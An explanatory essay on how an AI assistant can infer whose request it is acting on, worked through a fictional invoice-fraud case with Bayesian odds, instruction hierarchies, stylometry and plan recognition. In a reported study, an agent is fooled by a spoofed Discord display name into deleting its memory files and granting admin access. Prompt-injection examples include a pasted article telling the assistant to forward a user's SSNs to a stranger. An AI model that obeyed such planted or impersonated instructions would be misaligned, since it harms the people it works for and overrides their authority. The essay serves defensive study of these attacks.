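# How an AI assistant should infer whose request it is acting on

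## What does it mean to act on someone's request?

An AI assistant is a program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks for people, such as answering mail, editing files, booking travel and, increasingly, spending money. Its principals are the people and organisations it acts for and whose instructions it should give weight to. But most of the text an assistant reads comes from other sources, such as web pages, forwarded mail, the user's colleagues and other programs, and that text often includes requests. Principal attribution is the judgement of which principal, if any, a request comes from. An assistant has to make this judgement before it can sensibly decide whether to do what the request asks.

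Suppose Dana is travelling and has told her assistant to deal with routine mail. A message arrives from Lee, a contractor. Lee attaches an invoice, gives the details of a new bank account, and writes that Dana has already approved the payment, quoting her: "Yes, pay it to the new account." Lee asks for the money today. The assistant can make payments. (This is no longer far-fetched. ChatGPT now has a Wallet feature that lets its agents make purchases for the user, as Bonk reported in *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026).)

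Whether the assistant should pay depends on whose request it is. If Dana approved the payment, making it is the job she gave the assistant, and a delay leaves Lee out of pocket. If she didn't, the money may go to a thief. The payment and the text of the message are the same in both cases, so an assistant that screened requests only for harmful content would find nothing wrong in either.

### Sender, author, wish and authority

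"Whose request is it?" runs together four questions. They usually have the same answer, which is why people seldom separate them.

The sender of a message is whoever or whatever delivered it to the assistant, in this case Lee's mail account. The author is whoever chose the words. This might not be Lee, since a thief may have taken over the account, or Lee may have passed on a text that somebody else drafted. A message can also have several authors. Here, the sentence in quotation marks is presented as Dana's and the rest as Lee's.

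A request can express the wish of someone other than the person who wrote it. When a secretary writes "the director would like the report by Friday", the demand comes from the director. Lee's message likewise contains a reported instruction, meaning an instruction that reaches the assistant as a quotation or paraphrase of what someone else said. The report may be accurate or invented, or Dana may have said those words about an earlier invoice.

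That leaves authority, which is what a person is entitled to have the assistant do. Authority depends on both the person and the act. Dana can have her assistant answer her mail, but that doesn't mean she can have it send her employer's money anywhere she likes.

Each of the four answers can be a different person. Suppose Dana tells Lee on the phone that she is happy for the invoice to go to the new account. Lee's bookkeeper, Priya, drafts a message that quotes Dana directly, and Lee sends it unchanged. Dana's company lets her approve invoices, but only Omar, the finance director, may approve a change of bank details. Lee is the sender, Priya is the author, Dana is the person whose wish the message reports, and Omar is the only one who can authorise the payment. Although nobody has lied, the assistant should not pay until Omar agrees.

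A genuine request can also come from an unfamiliar sender. If Dana loses her phone and writes from a hotel computer, the assistant may receive the request from an address it has never seen, even though the request expresses her wish and she has the authority to make it. The sender and the author are therefore evidence, sometimes poor evidence, of whose wish a request expresses. Even when the wish is genuine, the person may lack the authority to make the request. An assistant commits a wrongful action when it carries out a request that no authorized principal made, and a wrongful refusal when it declines or delays one that an authorized principal did make.

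### What the model receives

A human secretary can tell sources apart by the voice on the phone, the letterhead, or whether a request comes from an email on the screen or the boss in the doorway. A language model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The software around the model assembles this sequence from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the model's own earlier output and the contents of whatever the model has opened. Special markers divide the sequence into sections and give each a label, called its role. The model then generates the text that comes next, which may include a command to a tool, such as one that makes payments.

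OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, defines five roles. These would apply to Dana's case roughly as follows.

| Role | What it holds | In Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| System | Messages that OpenAI adds | General rules of the service |
| Developer | Messages from the maker of the application | The mail product's standing instructions |
| User | Input from end users, or any other data for the model | Dana's request to deal with routine mail |
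| Assistant | Text that the model generated | The command to open the inbox |
| Tool | Output of a program | Lee's message, with the quotation of Dana inside it |

A role records the channel through which text arrived. It comes closest to answering who sent the text, but doesn't answer even that reliably. Under OpenAI's definitions, the user role is also a catch-all for data, and developers may submit "assistant" messages that the model never produced. When a developer reaches the model through OpenAI's programming interface, the model can't determine whether there is an end user distinct from the developer. The tool label on Lee's message correctly shows that a mail program delivered the text, but not whether Lee wrote it or whether Dana agreed.

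An assistant receives its instructions and the material it reads in one sequence of text, so anyone who can add text to that sequence can try to pass for a principal. Prompt injection is text placed in that material to make the assistant mistake it for a principal's instruction. OpenAI gives the example of a web page that tells visiting language models to include a certain link in their answer. Another example is a spam comment with a note telling the model that sorts the comments that this one is definitely not spam.

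Those two are easy for a human reader to spot, but Lee's message is not. It is prompt injection if a thief wrote it so that the assistant would take it for Dana's instruction, and ordinary mail if Lee wrote it in good faith. The wording could be identical in both cases, so the text alone may not be enough to tell them apart.

### Ranking the sources

The best-known response to prompt injection is to rank the roles. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace and colleagues (2024) compared language models to operating systems, which reserve certain powers for trusted code running in kernel mode and restrict all other code. They argued that language models at the time in effect ran every instruction in kernel mode, including those from strangers. They proposed an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of roles in which the model should follow the higher-ranking source when two instructions conflict.

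*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the work of Wallace and colleagues as the first attempt to solve the problem by training. They used three ranked levels, created examples in which the levels conflicted, and trained GPT-3.5 on them. The 2026 paper uses five levels and trains the model to prefer the right answer to the wrong one by a larger margin when the conflicting sources are further apart in rank.

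OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* argues that if capable models weighed each instruction on its merits instead of ranking instructions by source, the company would have to train them on its own view of what is good for society, and would end up deciding what is moral for everyone. OpenAI prefers a chain of command that its models follow even where some people would dislike the result. Dana's case suggests a more mundane reason to rank by source. Whether to pay a contractor on Tuesday or the following Monday is mostly not a moral question. It is Dana's or Omar's decision, and an assistant can't tell what they decided from the merits of the payment.

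### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. Askell and Carlsmith, who wrote most of it, use "principals" to mean those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. They distinguish principals from people whose interests Claude should give weight to, such as third parties in a conversation. Claude has three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators (the businesses and individuals who build products on Claude) and users. Claude should trust them roughly in that order, but the order isn't strict, because users are entitled to some things whatever the operator wants.

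Lee is none of the three. The nearest cases in Anthropic's text are the other party to a conversation that Claude is translating and the other side in a negotiation. Claude should be honest and considerate towards the latter without representing their interests. On this view, the assistant should reply to Lee civilly and truthfully, but it need not make a payment just because Lee asks for one.

Whether a party is a principal also depends on its role in a particular exchange. In an example from Anthropic, one Claude model manages other copies of Claude. The managing copy acts as their operator or user, and they should treat its instructions as coming from one. Whatever they send back counts only as information.

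Anthropic applies the same treatment to documents, search results and the output of tools. In its example, which is close to Dana's situation, a user shares an email that contains instructions. Claude should not follow them directly, but should take into account that the email contains them when it works out what its principals' guidance requires. An assistant still has to consider the requests in an inbox, because most routine mail consists of people asking for things and it couldn't deal with mail if it disregarded them all. Under this rule, the assistant should work out what Dana's instruction to deal with routine mail requires, given that Lee wants money and says Dana approved it.

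If a user's message contains unverified text presented as coming from the operator or Anthropic, Claude should be wary of giving it more than a user's level of trust. Claude can be less wary if the text is an instruction to be more cautious. Suppose the operator allows swearing, but the user's message includes a supposed operator instruction not to swear. Claude can follow it, because it would stop swearing if the user asked.

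That reasoning applies well beyond swearing. The assistant needs to work out who made a request only when the right response depends on it. If Lee had written that Dana likes short replies, the assistant could write a short reply without working out whether she had said so. But whether it should make a payment to a new account depends almost entirely on whether she asked for it.

Anthropic acknowledges that this doesn't cover everything, and that roles may be ambiguous or clear only from context in long autonomous tasks with several models and tools. It asks Claude to use discernment in those cases and says that more detailed guidance will probably follow.

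### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI has ranked sources of instructions since its first Model Spec in 2024. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes that version's order as platform, developer, user, tool, along with a rule that models treat instructions in quoted text as information. By October 2025 OpenAI had six levels. Root rules come first, and only the Spec and its detailed policies can contain them. System messages, developers' instructions and users' instructions follow in that order, and then guidelines, which are defaults that context alone can override. The bottom level, "no authority", covers tool output, the model's own earlier messages, and quoted or untrusted text wherever it appears. Dana's supposed approval belongs there both because it is a quotation and because it appears in tool output.

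Text at the bottom can acquire some authority by delegation, which is a principal's grant that another person's words may direct the assistant within some scope. OpenAI accepts that users often delegate without saying so. Someone who asks a coding assistant to build a feature expects it to follow the instructions in the project's README file. The assistant then has to judge which instructions the user would want it to follow:

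- it should ignore those that clearly have nothing to do with the task;
- it should follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk;
- it should ask about those that might be intended but could have serious side effects;
- otherwise it should act on its best guess, and say prominently that it was guessing.

How well the user knows and controls the source also matters. OpenAI wants the assistant to trust a file of instructions in the current project more than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and not to trust a random web page at all. An inbox seems closer to the web page, since anyone with Dana's address can put text in it. Dana may well have intended the assistant to act on Lee's request, but doing so would be hard to undo, so the assistant should ask Dana first.

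The trouble can also start in the user's own message. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article on productivity and wants a summary for colleagues. The last line of the pasted text asks the assistant to search the user's email for "SSN" (social security number) and forward any matches to a stranger. That line carries the user label because the user sent it, but somebody else probably wrote it and the user may never have noticed it. OpenAI wants the assistant to draft the summary, point out the odd line and ask whether the user meant it. More generally, it wants the assistant to work out where unmarked text from another source begins and ends, and to treat that text as if it were in quotation marks. The model therefore has to infer who wrote each part of a message before it can apply the ranking.

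OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models need to understand human intentions to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI reorganised the guidance around five values and placed the chain of command under faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy within the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

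Some smaller changes do affect Dana. Manipulation by third parties is now its own category of risk, whereas the 2025 version mentioned it under "misaligned goals", alongside misunderstandings of the task. OpenAI also moved the rule on controlling side effects from root level to user level, so users can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets this, though it may change little in practice, given what users could already permit. If anything, a forger now has more to gain by faking a message in which Dana waives the checks.

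The largest addition concerns context, such as memories and past conversations. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that the model should keep what the user said apart from what it inferred, and that an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. When an action is costly, or the situation is unclear or sensitive, the model should disclose its assumption or ask. Cornelißen gives the example of an agent that pays invoices automatically but asks first when the bank details have changed.

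That is very nearly Dana's case, and asking is surely the right response. But Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and teach little about difficult cases, and that seems true of this one, at least as Cornelißen summarises it. New bank details are a familiar warning sign of invoice fraud, and asking is easy when the user is there to answer. Lee's message is harder because it already contains what looks like Dana's answer, and because Dana is travelling and may not reply today.

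All of this describes the companies' aims. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), and Askell and Carlsmith admit something similar about Claude.

### Why a ranking does not finish the job

An instruction hierarchy is a rule that takes a set of instructions, each paired with its source, and returns the one whose source ranks highest. To apply the rule, the assistant must already know each instruction's source. But it receives text paired with roles, which the surrounding software assigned based on the channel each piece of text came through.

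If a label is wrong, good training makes the damage worse. *When Context Gets Root* (2026), a paper on how text gains undue privilege in the software around language models, makes this point: developers have trained models to give more influence to whatever carries a privileged label, so correct labelling becomes a security requirement in itself. A model that respected the hierarchy without fail would also obey a forged system message without fail. (Models can also misjudge roles whose labels are correct, which is a separate failure.)

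In Dana's case the label is right, but the ranking still doesn't settle what to do. A hierarchy resolves conflicts between instructions, and there appears to be no conflict here. Dana wants routine mail dealt with, Lee wants to be paid, and Dana agrees to the payment if the quotation is genuine. Dana outranks Lee, but that doesn't help because Lee claims to be passing on Dana's decision.

The assistant could apply the default strictly and never act on a quotation in an email. No thief could then collect a payment this way, but an honest Lee with a real approval would also have to wait, at least until Dana next looked at her messages. Whether preventing the theft justifies that delay depends partly on how likely it is that Dana said what Lee reports, and a ranking of roles can't be used to work out that probability.

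## How can the source of a request be inferred from evidence?

Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, and it gives a way to work out how likely it is that Dana said what Lee reports. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a claim with a probability of 75% has odds of 3 to 1. In this form the rule is:

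posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a request is genuine before the assistant looks at the details of the message. The request in Lee's message is genuine if Dana approved this payment to this account and false if she didn't, whether because a thief invented the approval or Lee misunderstood her.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours the request being genuine over its being false. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the request is genuine, divided by the probability of seeing it if the request is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the request is genuine, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. To get the posterior odds, which are the odds after taking the evidence into account, the assistant multiplies the starting odds by the ratio for each piece of evidence.

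Forensic linguists use the same rule when a court wants to know who wrote a document. According to Nini and colleagues in *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024), the linguist's job is only to estimate the likelihood ratio. An assistant also has to estimate the prior odds, because it has nobody to leave them to.

### The odds that Dana approved

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 2% of messages like Lee's are false, so the prior odds are 49 to 1 that Lee's message is true. The quotation sounds like Dana, and the invoice names a new bank account.

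| Evidence | Probability if genuine | Probability if false | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 49 to 1 |
| Quotation in Dana's style | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 55.1 to 1 |
| New bank account | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.056 | 3.06 to 1 |

Odds of 3.06 to 1 correspond to a probability of 3.06 / 4.06, or about 0.75, that the approval is genuine. The chance that it is false has risen from 2% to about 25%, almost entirely because of the new account. The quotation is the only part of the message that looks like permission, but it hardly changes the odds because a thief would have written something similar. The approval is still probably genuine because false messages were rare to begin with, even though a new account is 18 times as common in false messages as in genuine ones.

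(Whether 75% is enough to act on depends on what each mistake would cost. It also says nothing about authority, since Omar would still have to agree to the new account.)

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent within each group. Among false messages, for instance, those from a new account must be as likely as the rest to sound like Dana. If the evidence isn't independent, the assistant should calculate each new ratio using only messages that share the evidence it has already counted.

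Ignoring this can make an assistant too suspicious. Lee also asks for the money today. Suppose 20% of genuine messages and 60% of false ones are urgent. Multiplying the odds by another third lowers the probability that Dana approved to 51%. But contractors who have just changed banks may be in a hurry because the old account is closing. If 60% of genuine messages with a new account are urgent too, urgency doesn't help distinguish genuine messages from false ones, and the probability should stay at 75%.

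Treating details as independent can also make an assistant too trusting. Suppose Lee's message correctly gives the invoice number, the name of Dana's project and the city she is visiting. Each detail has a probability of 0.9 if the message is genuine and 0.3 if it is false. If the assistant treats the details as independent, together they multiply the odds that the message is genuine by 27 and raise the probability to 99%. But someone who has read Dana's mail knows all three details, while someone who hasn't read it probably knows none. If 30% of false messages come from people who have read her mail, all three details appear together in 30% of false messages and about 73% of genuine ones. The combined ratio is only 2.4, and the probability is 88%. This seems the more dangerous mistake, because anyone who breaks into a mailbox gets all of its details at once.

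### Evidence from the channel and from the content

Channel evidence is about how a message arrived, such as which account sent it and how the sender logged in. Content evidence is in the message itself and includes the writing style, what the author seems to know, and manners, such as whether Dana would normally say please.

A sender can write anything in a message but has less control over the channel, because a mail service or chat platform records which account the message came from. Senders can still control some of what appears next to a message, such as a display name. In one case study in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a researcher on the chat platform Discord changed their display name to that of an AI agent's owner and asked the agent for privileged actions. The agent refused because Discord gives each user a permanent ID, and the researcher's didn't match the owner's. The researcher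 then opened a new private channel under the same false name. There the agent had no record of the earlier exchange and relied mostly on the display name and the tone of the conversation. It accepted the researcher as its owner and, at the researcher's request, deleted its memory files and handed over administrative access.

Checking the researcher's permanent Discord ID number would have shown the agent that the researcher wasn't its owner. *Agents of Chaos* suggests writing the owner's ID into the agent's instructions so that the agent can check it in any Discord channel. This is harder for an agent that works across several services that don't share an ID.

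In Dana's case, the channel evidence covers only Lee, because Dana's approval arrived inside Lee's mail. A normal login to Lee's account makes it less likely that a stranger wrote the message, but it can't show that Lee quoted Dana correctly. Reported instructions generally have this weakness, because the assistant has no channel evidence about the person whose wish matters most.

The assistant handles Dana's mail, so it may be able to find evidence of her approval there. Suppose Dana gives 80% of her approvals by email, and a matching approval would appear in her sent mail in only 1% of cases where she hadn't approved (perhaps because a thief had got into her account too). If the assistant finds a matching approval, the likelihood ratio is 80 and the probability that she approved rises from 75% to more than 99%. If it finds nothing, the ratio is about 0.2 and the probability falls to 38%.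 Either result is much stronger evidence than the style of the quotation could be.

### Why cheap cues lose their weight

The likelihood ratio of a cue depends partly on what impostors do, so it can change even if genuine messages stay the same. Suppose Dana ends 90% of her messages with "Onwards, D." and at first only 5% of false messages end this way. The sign-off then has a ratio of 18. Once impostors learn that assistants look for sign-offs, they can copy hers from any message she has sent, so the 5% rises towards 90% and the ratio falls towards 1. If impostors always include the sign-off and Dana sometimes forgets it, the ratio falls below 1 and the sign-off becomes slight evidence that a message is false.

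A cue that is expensive to fake stays reliable for longer, because impostors will copy it only if they expect to profit. Suppose faking a cue costs $200 and raises the chance of a successful fraud by ten percentage points. A thief would then profit from faking it only for payments above $2,000, so the cue can be good evidence that a request to pay a $300 invoice is genuine but poor evidence for a $30,000 one.

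In *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), Cui, Dias and Ye studied Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short jobs with a cover letter. Tailoring a letter to the job used to take effort, and workers who did it were more likely to hear back. In April 2023 the site gave some of its paying members a tool that wrote tailored letters in one click, and employers couldn't see who had used it. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, which are harder to fake, and the correlation between those scores and callbacks rose by 22%. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert used a different measure of tailoring and found a similar decline on the same site.

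These workers weren't impostors, and a correlation with callbacks measures how employers reacted, not a likelihood ratio. But two details seem relevant to Dana. Workers had used the tool for only about 17% of the letters, so a cue can lose much of its value while most people still produce it by their own effort. Tailoring also lost value in letters written without the tool, so forgery harms honest senders too, because their real cues stop working.

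A secret remains useful evidence because an impostor can't copy what they don't know. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, designed a game in which players had to tell a friend from an impersonator in a text chat. They gave the players a topic to discuss and banned personal questions unrelated to it, because asking about last year's birthday present would have made the game trivial. But a secret works only until the impostor learns it. If Dana and Lee have ever discussed theirs by email, someone who has broken into either mailbox may know it.

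### Can writing style still identify a person?

Stylometry measures writing style, using features such as how often someone uses common words or where they put commas. Authorship verification uses these measurements to judge whether a particular person wrote a disputed text, by comparing it with texts that the person certainly wrote.

One way to judge whether a particular person wrote a text is LambdaG, which Nini and colleagues introduced. It masks the words that carry the topic and keeps grammatical words such as "of" and "which". It then builds a statistical model of how that person strings these words together, builds similar models from other people's writing, and compares how probable the disputed text is under each.

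Most authorship verification methods produce a similarity score. To convert it into a likelihood ratio, an analyst has to run the method on many pairs of texts with known authors and measure how much more often each score occurs when the authors are the same than when they differ. According to *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026), no current method gives well-calibrated ratios without a separate step of this kind. An assistant's impression that a message "sounds like Dana" also has to be tested this way before anyone can express its strength as a number.

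Impostors imitated other people's writing styles long before language models existed. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and then wrote to her family and friends as her for almost three years. He had noticed that she used a lot of semicolons, so he did the same. Forensic linguists could still tell their writing apart because she used semicolons for a different grammatical purpose, a habit that is hard to copy without noticing it.

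Zeng and Nini tested whether a language model does better. They gave GPT-4o samples of a person's emails, text messages or tweets and had it rewrite somebody else's text in that person's style. They tried four ways of prompting, from a one-sentence request to a procedure in which the model drafted several plans and voted on them. Six verification methods, including LambdaG, rejected most of the imitations, and the elaborate prompts worked no better than the simple one. The imitations seem to have stood out partly because GPT-4o used a more varied vocabulary than the people it was imitating. The verdicts were least confident for emails, which is a disadvantage in Dana's case.

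In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) ran a similar test on six newer models around the end of 2025. They picked 100 Amazon reviewers with very consistent styles, showed each model three reviews by one of them, and asked for a new review of a different kind of product. An imitation succeeded if a verification model placed it close enough to the real reviews to count as the same author's work. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded.

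Gemini succeeded largely by copying. Under each of two prompts, its reviews contained about 700 sentences copied exactly from the samples, even though one prompt told it not to copy. By comparison, the reviewers' own texts had 58 exact matches with each other. Gupta and Ishihara reasonably decline to call this imitation of style, but copying would serve an impersonator just as well.

Given these rates, the value of style as evidence depends heavily on which model an impostor uses. If 90% of a reviewer's own new reviews would pass the same test, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 36 when impostors use Claude Opus but only 2.8 when they use Gemini 3 Pro. Since impostors can choose their model, the lower figure is safer to use.

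Even that may be too high. Alperin, Leekha and colleagues (2025), in *Masks and Mimicry*, got up to 78% of their imitations of fan-fiction writers past a neural verifier, which on the same assumption would lower the ratio to about 1.15. They attacked only one verifier, and its training data included other texts by the same writers, so the result may not carry over to the methods that forensic linguists use. But they also went further than prompting in some attacks, using models that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on examples of the style they wanted.

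Fine-tuning also helps models fool people. In *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), participants chatted for three minutes with someone they knew or with a model imitating that person. They accepted the real person as real in 71% of chats, the best prompted model in 25%, and a small model fine-tuned on the person's messages, with a searchable memory of their life, in 44%. A friend's judgment that the person is real therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.8 against the prompted model and 1.6 against the fine-tuned one. The computing for the fine-tuned model cost less than $5. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports a comparable change in fiction, where expert readers often preferred the AI's version of an author's voice after the model was trained on all of that author's work.

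People may be easy for an impersonator to fool. In a game designed by Wellyanto and colleagues, the impersonator was at first another human friend. Players identified the real person in 17 of 30 rounds, which is indistinguishable from chance in a sample that small. Those who guessed wrong were still 72% confident on average.

Genuine messages are becoming harder to recognise because AI assistants now rewrite some of them. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) proposes a measure called the Idiolect Erasure Rate (an idiolect is one person's way of using language), which is the number of percentage points by which a program's accuracy at naming authors drops after an AI assistant has rewritten their messages. If Dana has an assistant polish her mail, her real approvals may not sound like her. A message in her style is then weaker evidence that she wrote it, and one in another style is less suspicious.

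So style can still be useful when the text is long, the method is calibrated, and the impostor only prompts a model. Lee's message meets none of these conditions. Gupta and Ishihara compared reviews of about 700 words, and Alperin and colleagues cut their texts to about 250 tokens because earlier work had found this to be the minimum for reliable results. The quotation from Dana is seven words long. Dana may also have really written the sentence, but about an earlier invoice. Even a perfect verifier would then confirm that the words were hers, and the approval would still be false. If the ratio of 1.125 is wrong, it is probably too high.

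### Where the prior odds come from

The 2% base rate in Dana's example matters as much as any of the evidence. With the same message and the same two likelihood ratios, other base rates give very different answers.

| Share of such messages that are false | Probability that Dana approved |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 93% |
| 2% | 75% |
| 10% | 36% |

Any of these rates could be right for some organization. A small firm whose contractors all know each other may rarely see a false approval, while a large company's finance department may see them every week.

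Public statistics don't help much in estimating what share of payment requests are fraudulent, because people don't report honest requests to the FBI. IC3, the FBI's complaint centre for internet crime, puts 2025 losses from business email compromise at $3 billion. In this kind of fraud, a criminal takes over or imitates a business mail account to redirect payments, as the sender of Lee's message may be doing. SecurityWeek reports that the centre received 1,008,597 complaints of all kinds in 2025, up from 860,000 the year before. These figures suggest that the problem is large and growing.

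It is also unclear which messages count as "such messages". The 2% was for messages like Lee's in general, before the assistant considered the bank account. An assistant could instead start from the share of false messages among those that announce a new account, which is about 27% on the numbers above. That is just as legitimate, but this prior already includes the evidence of the new account. An assistant that also multiplied by the ratio for the new account would count that evidence twice and put the probability that Dana approved at about 15% instead of the correct 75%.

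A harder problem is that the base rate depends on how the assistant behaves. An assistant that acts on false messages will attract more of them, whereas testing for a disease doesn't make it more common. Fraudsters also choose when to write, so the rate from an ordinary week may be too low for a week when a thief knows that Dana is travelling. And a good record so far is weak evidence of safety. *Agents of Chaos* notes that several researchers failed to impersonate the agent's owner before one succeeded. Anyone who knew the method could then reuse it, and a researcher did so in another of the case studies.

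An assistant therefore shouldn't rely on a single figure for the prior. It can try a range of plausible rates and see whether the answer changes. With Lee's message alone, the probability falls from 93% if 0.5% of such messages are false to 36% if 10% are. If the assistant also finds the approval in Dana's sent mail, the probability is about 98% even at the 10% rate, provided that thieves haven't become better at planting such approvals.

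## What does the plan behind a request show about who made it?

The purpose of a request is also evidence of whose it is. Suppose Dana has asked her assistant to book a trip to a conference in Lisbon. A request for her passport number fits that task, but a request for her last three invoices doesn't.

Plan recognition means inferring someone's goal and plan from some of their actions or utterances. Researchers developed it to work out what a known person is trying to do. An assistant judging whose request it has received instead knows roughly what Dana is trying to do, and has to work out whether the request is part of her plan or someone else's.

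### Answering the plan behind a question

Cohen, Perrault and Allen (1982), in *Beyond question answering*, observed that people expect a question-answering system to respond to goals they haven't stated. Such a system should therefore recognise the user's plan and then plan a helpful reply. Perrault and Allen (1980), in *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts*, had earlier described a customer who asks a shop clerk "Where are the steaks?" and gets the answer "How many do you want?" The clerk has inferred that the customer wants steaks and has decided to fetch them.

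Their own program simulated an information clerk at a railway station. It worked backwards from an utterance to the speaker's possible plans. One rule was that if someone wants an act done, they plausibly want its effects. Another was that if they want the precondition of an act to hold, they plausibly want the act. Someone who asks "Can you reach the salt?" may want the hearer to be able to reach it, and so may want the hearer to reach it and pass it. These rules produce many candidate plans, so the program rated them. It lowered a plan's rating if a step was impossible, or if the result already held or was something the speaker wouldn't want. A request to book Dana a room for a night she has already booked would therefore score badly.

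Perrault and Allen analysed the sentence "John asked me to ask you to leave", which is very close to Lee's message. The speaker may be asking the hearer to leave and giving a reason, telling the hearer what John wants, or reporting what John did. Their rules can derive all three readings, which differ in whose request it is. But each reading covers only what the speaker means to convey. The hearer accepts a statement in a separate step, "decide to believe", which Perrault and Allen admit is simplistic. If a thief invented Dana's approval, a program could interpret Lee's message correctly and still wrongly believe it at that step.

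### Choosing between explanations

A single act usually fits several plans. Kautz and Allen proposed in 1986 looking for the smallest set of top-level goals that explains everything observed, according to Geib and Goldman's *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents* (2001). Suppose somebody asks the assistant for Dana's flight number. They may want to meet her at the airport, or to know when her flat will be empty. Either goal explains the question by itself, so the assistant can't choose between them by counting goals.

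Charniak and Goldman's answer was to use probabilities. In *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition* (1991), they built a Bayesian network, a diagram of possible events and the probabilities that link them, and used it to find the most probable plans. They developed the case further in 1993. Under their approach, the friendly explanation of the question about the flight is much more probable, because far more people meet travellers than burgle them. The approach still tends to favour simple explanations when the candidate goals are about equally common, since two separate goals are usually less probable than one.

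How far an observer can trust the evidence depends on whether the person being observed is trying to make their intentions clear. In *Plan Recognition*, Kautz distinguishes intended recognition from keyhole recognition, terms he credits to Cohen, Perrault and Allen. In intended recognition, the observer can assume that people are arranging their actions to make their intentions clear, as Dana does when she writes to her assistant. In keyhole recognition, the observer can't assume this, as when the assistant notices her putting three Lisbon meetings in her calendar.

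In adversarial recognition, the observed person tries to hide their plan or mislead the observer. Geib and Goldman (2003), in *Recognizing Plan/Goal Abandonment*, wrote that the vast majority of plan recognition research had assumed that the people observed were not hostile to recognition. A thief who writes to Dana's assistant is hard to classify because he wants the assistant to recognise a plan other than his own. He presents his message as a case of intended recognition, and an assistant that believes him will look for the most helpful reading of a forged request.

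Geib and Goldman used the example of a hacker, who has to scan a computer and break in before taking full control of it or changing its web page. An observer who sees the hacker take control, but didn't see the break-in, can conclude that it happened. Lee's message has a similar gap, because the payment depends on an approval that the assistant hasn't seen and that Dana may never have given.

No single goal in their example explains both taking full control and changing the web page, so they conclude that a hacker seen doing both is very probably pursuing two goals, stealing information and defacing the page. That conclusion is natural when there is only one hacker, but when an assistant reads text from many sources, a request that doesn't fit Dana's goal could show that Dana has a second goal or that a second person is involved.

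### From costs to probabilities

To weigh such a request with Bayes' rule, the assistant needs a likelihood, meaning the probability that someone with a given goal would do what it has observed. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), found a way to calculate one without a list of all the plans people might follow. Their method needs only a description of the available actions and their costs, and a planner, which is a program that finds cheap ways to reach a goal. It has four steps:

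1. For each possible goal, find the cheapest plan that includes the observed acts.
2. Find the cheapest plan for the same goal that doesn't include them.
3. Turn the difference between the two costs into a likelihood.
4. Multiply by the prior probability of the goal, and rescale so that the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

The third step uses this formula, where G is the goal, O is the observed acts and c is the cost of the cheapest plan:

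P(O | G) / P(not O | G) = exp(−β × [c(G, O) − c(G, not O)])

The positive constant β sets how strongly people prefer low-cost plans. Because the two probabilities on the left add up to 1, the likelihood is 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)), where Δ is the cost difference in the square brackets. When Δ is zero, the likelihood is one half. If the goal would cost more to reach without the acts, Δ is negative and the likelihood rises towards 1.

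In a simple example, someone on a grid can move up, down, left or right, and their first move is up. Their goal may be straight ahead, ahead to the left or ahead to the right. Reaching either side goal takes the same number of moves whether the first is up or sideways, so the likelihood of moving up first is 0.5 for each. Starting sideways would add two moves to the journey straight ahead, so the likelihood for that goal is 0.88 if β is 1. If the three goals were equally probable beforehand, the one straight ahead now has a probability of 47% and the others 27% each. A shortest route to any of the three can start with a move up, but the move favours the middle goal because only that goal's shortest route has to start that way.

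The method also works when people act inefficiently. An earlier version by Ramírez and Geffner kept a goal only if one of its optimal plans included every observed action. In one of their examples, someone wanders across a grid towards one of six goals. The earlier version rules out all six, while the new one ranks them. After the sixth step, the cost difference is about 3.17 for goal A and 0.83 for goal C. With β at 1, this makes C about 7.5 times as probable as A.

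They tested the method on six sets of problems. In one, the observer had to identify a simulated hacker's goal from about 15 possibilities. When the planner always found an optimal plan and the observer saw only 10% of the hacker's actions, an average of 1.8 goals tied for most probable, and the true goal was always among them. When the observer saw half the actions, only the true goal was rated most probable. But these hackers followed optimal plans and did not try to mislead anyone.

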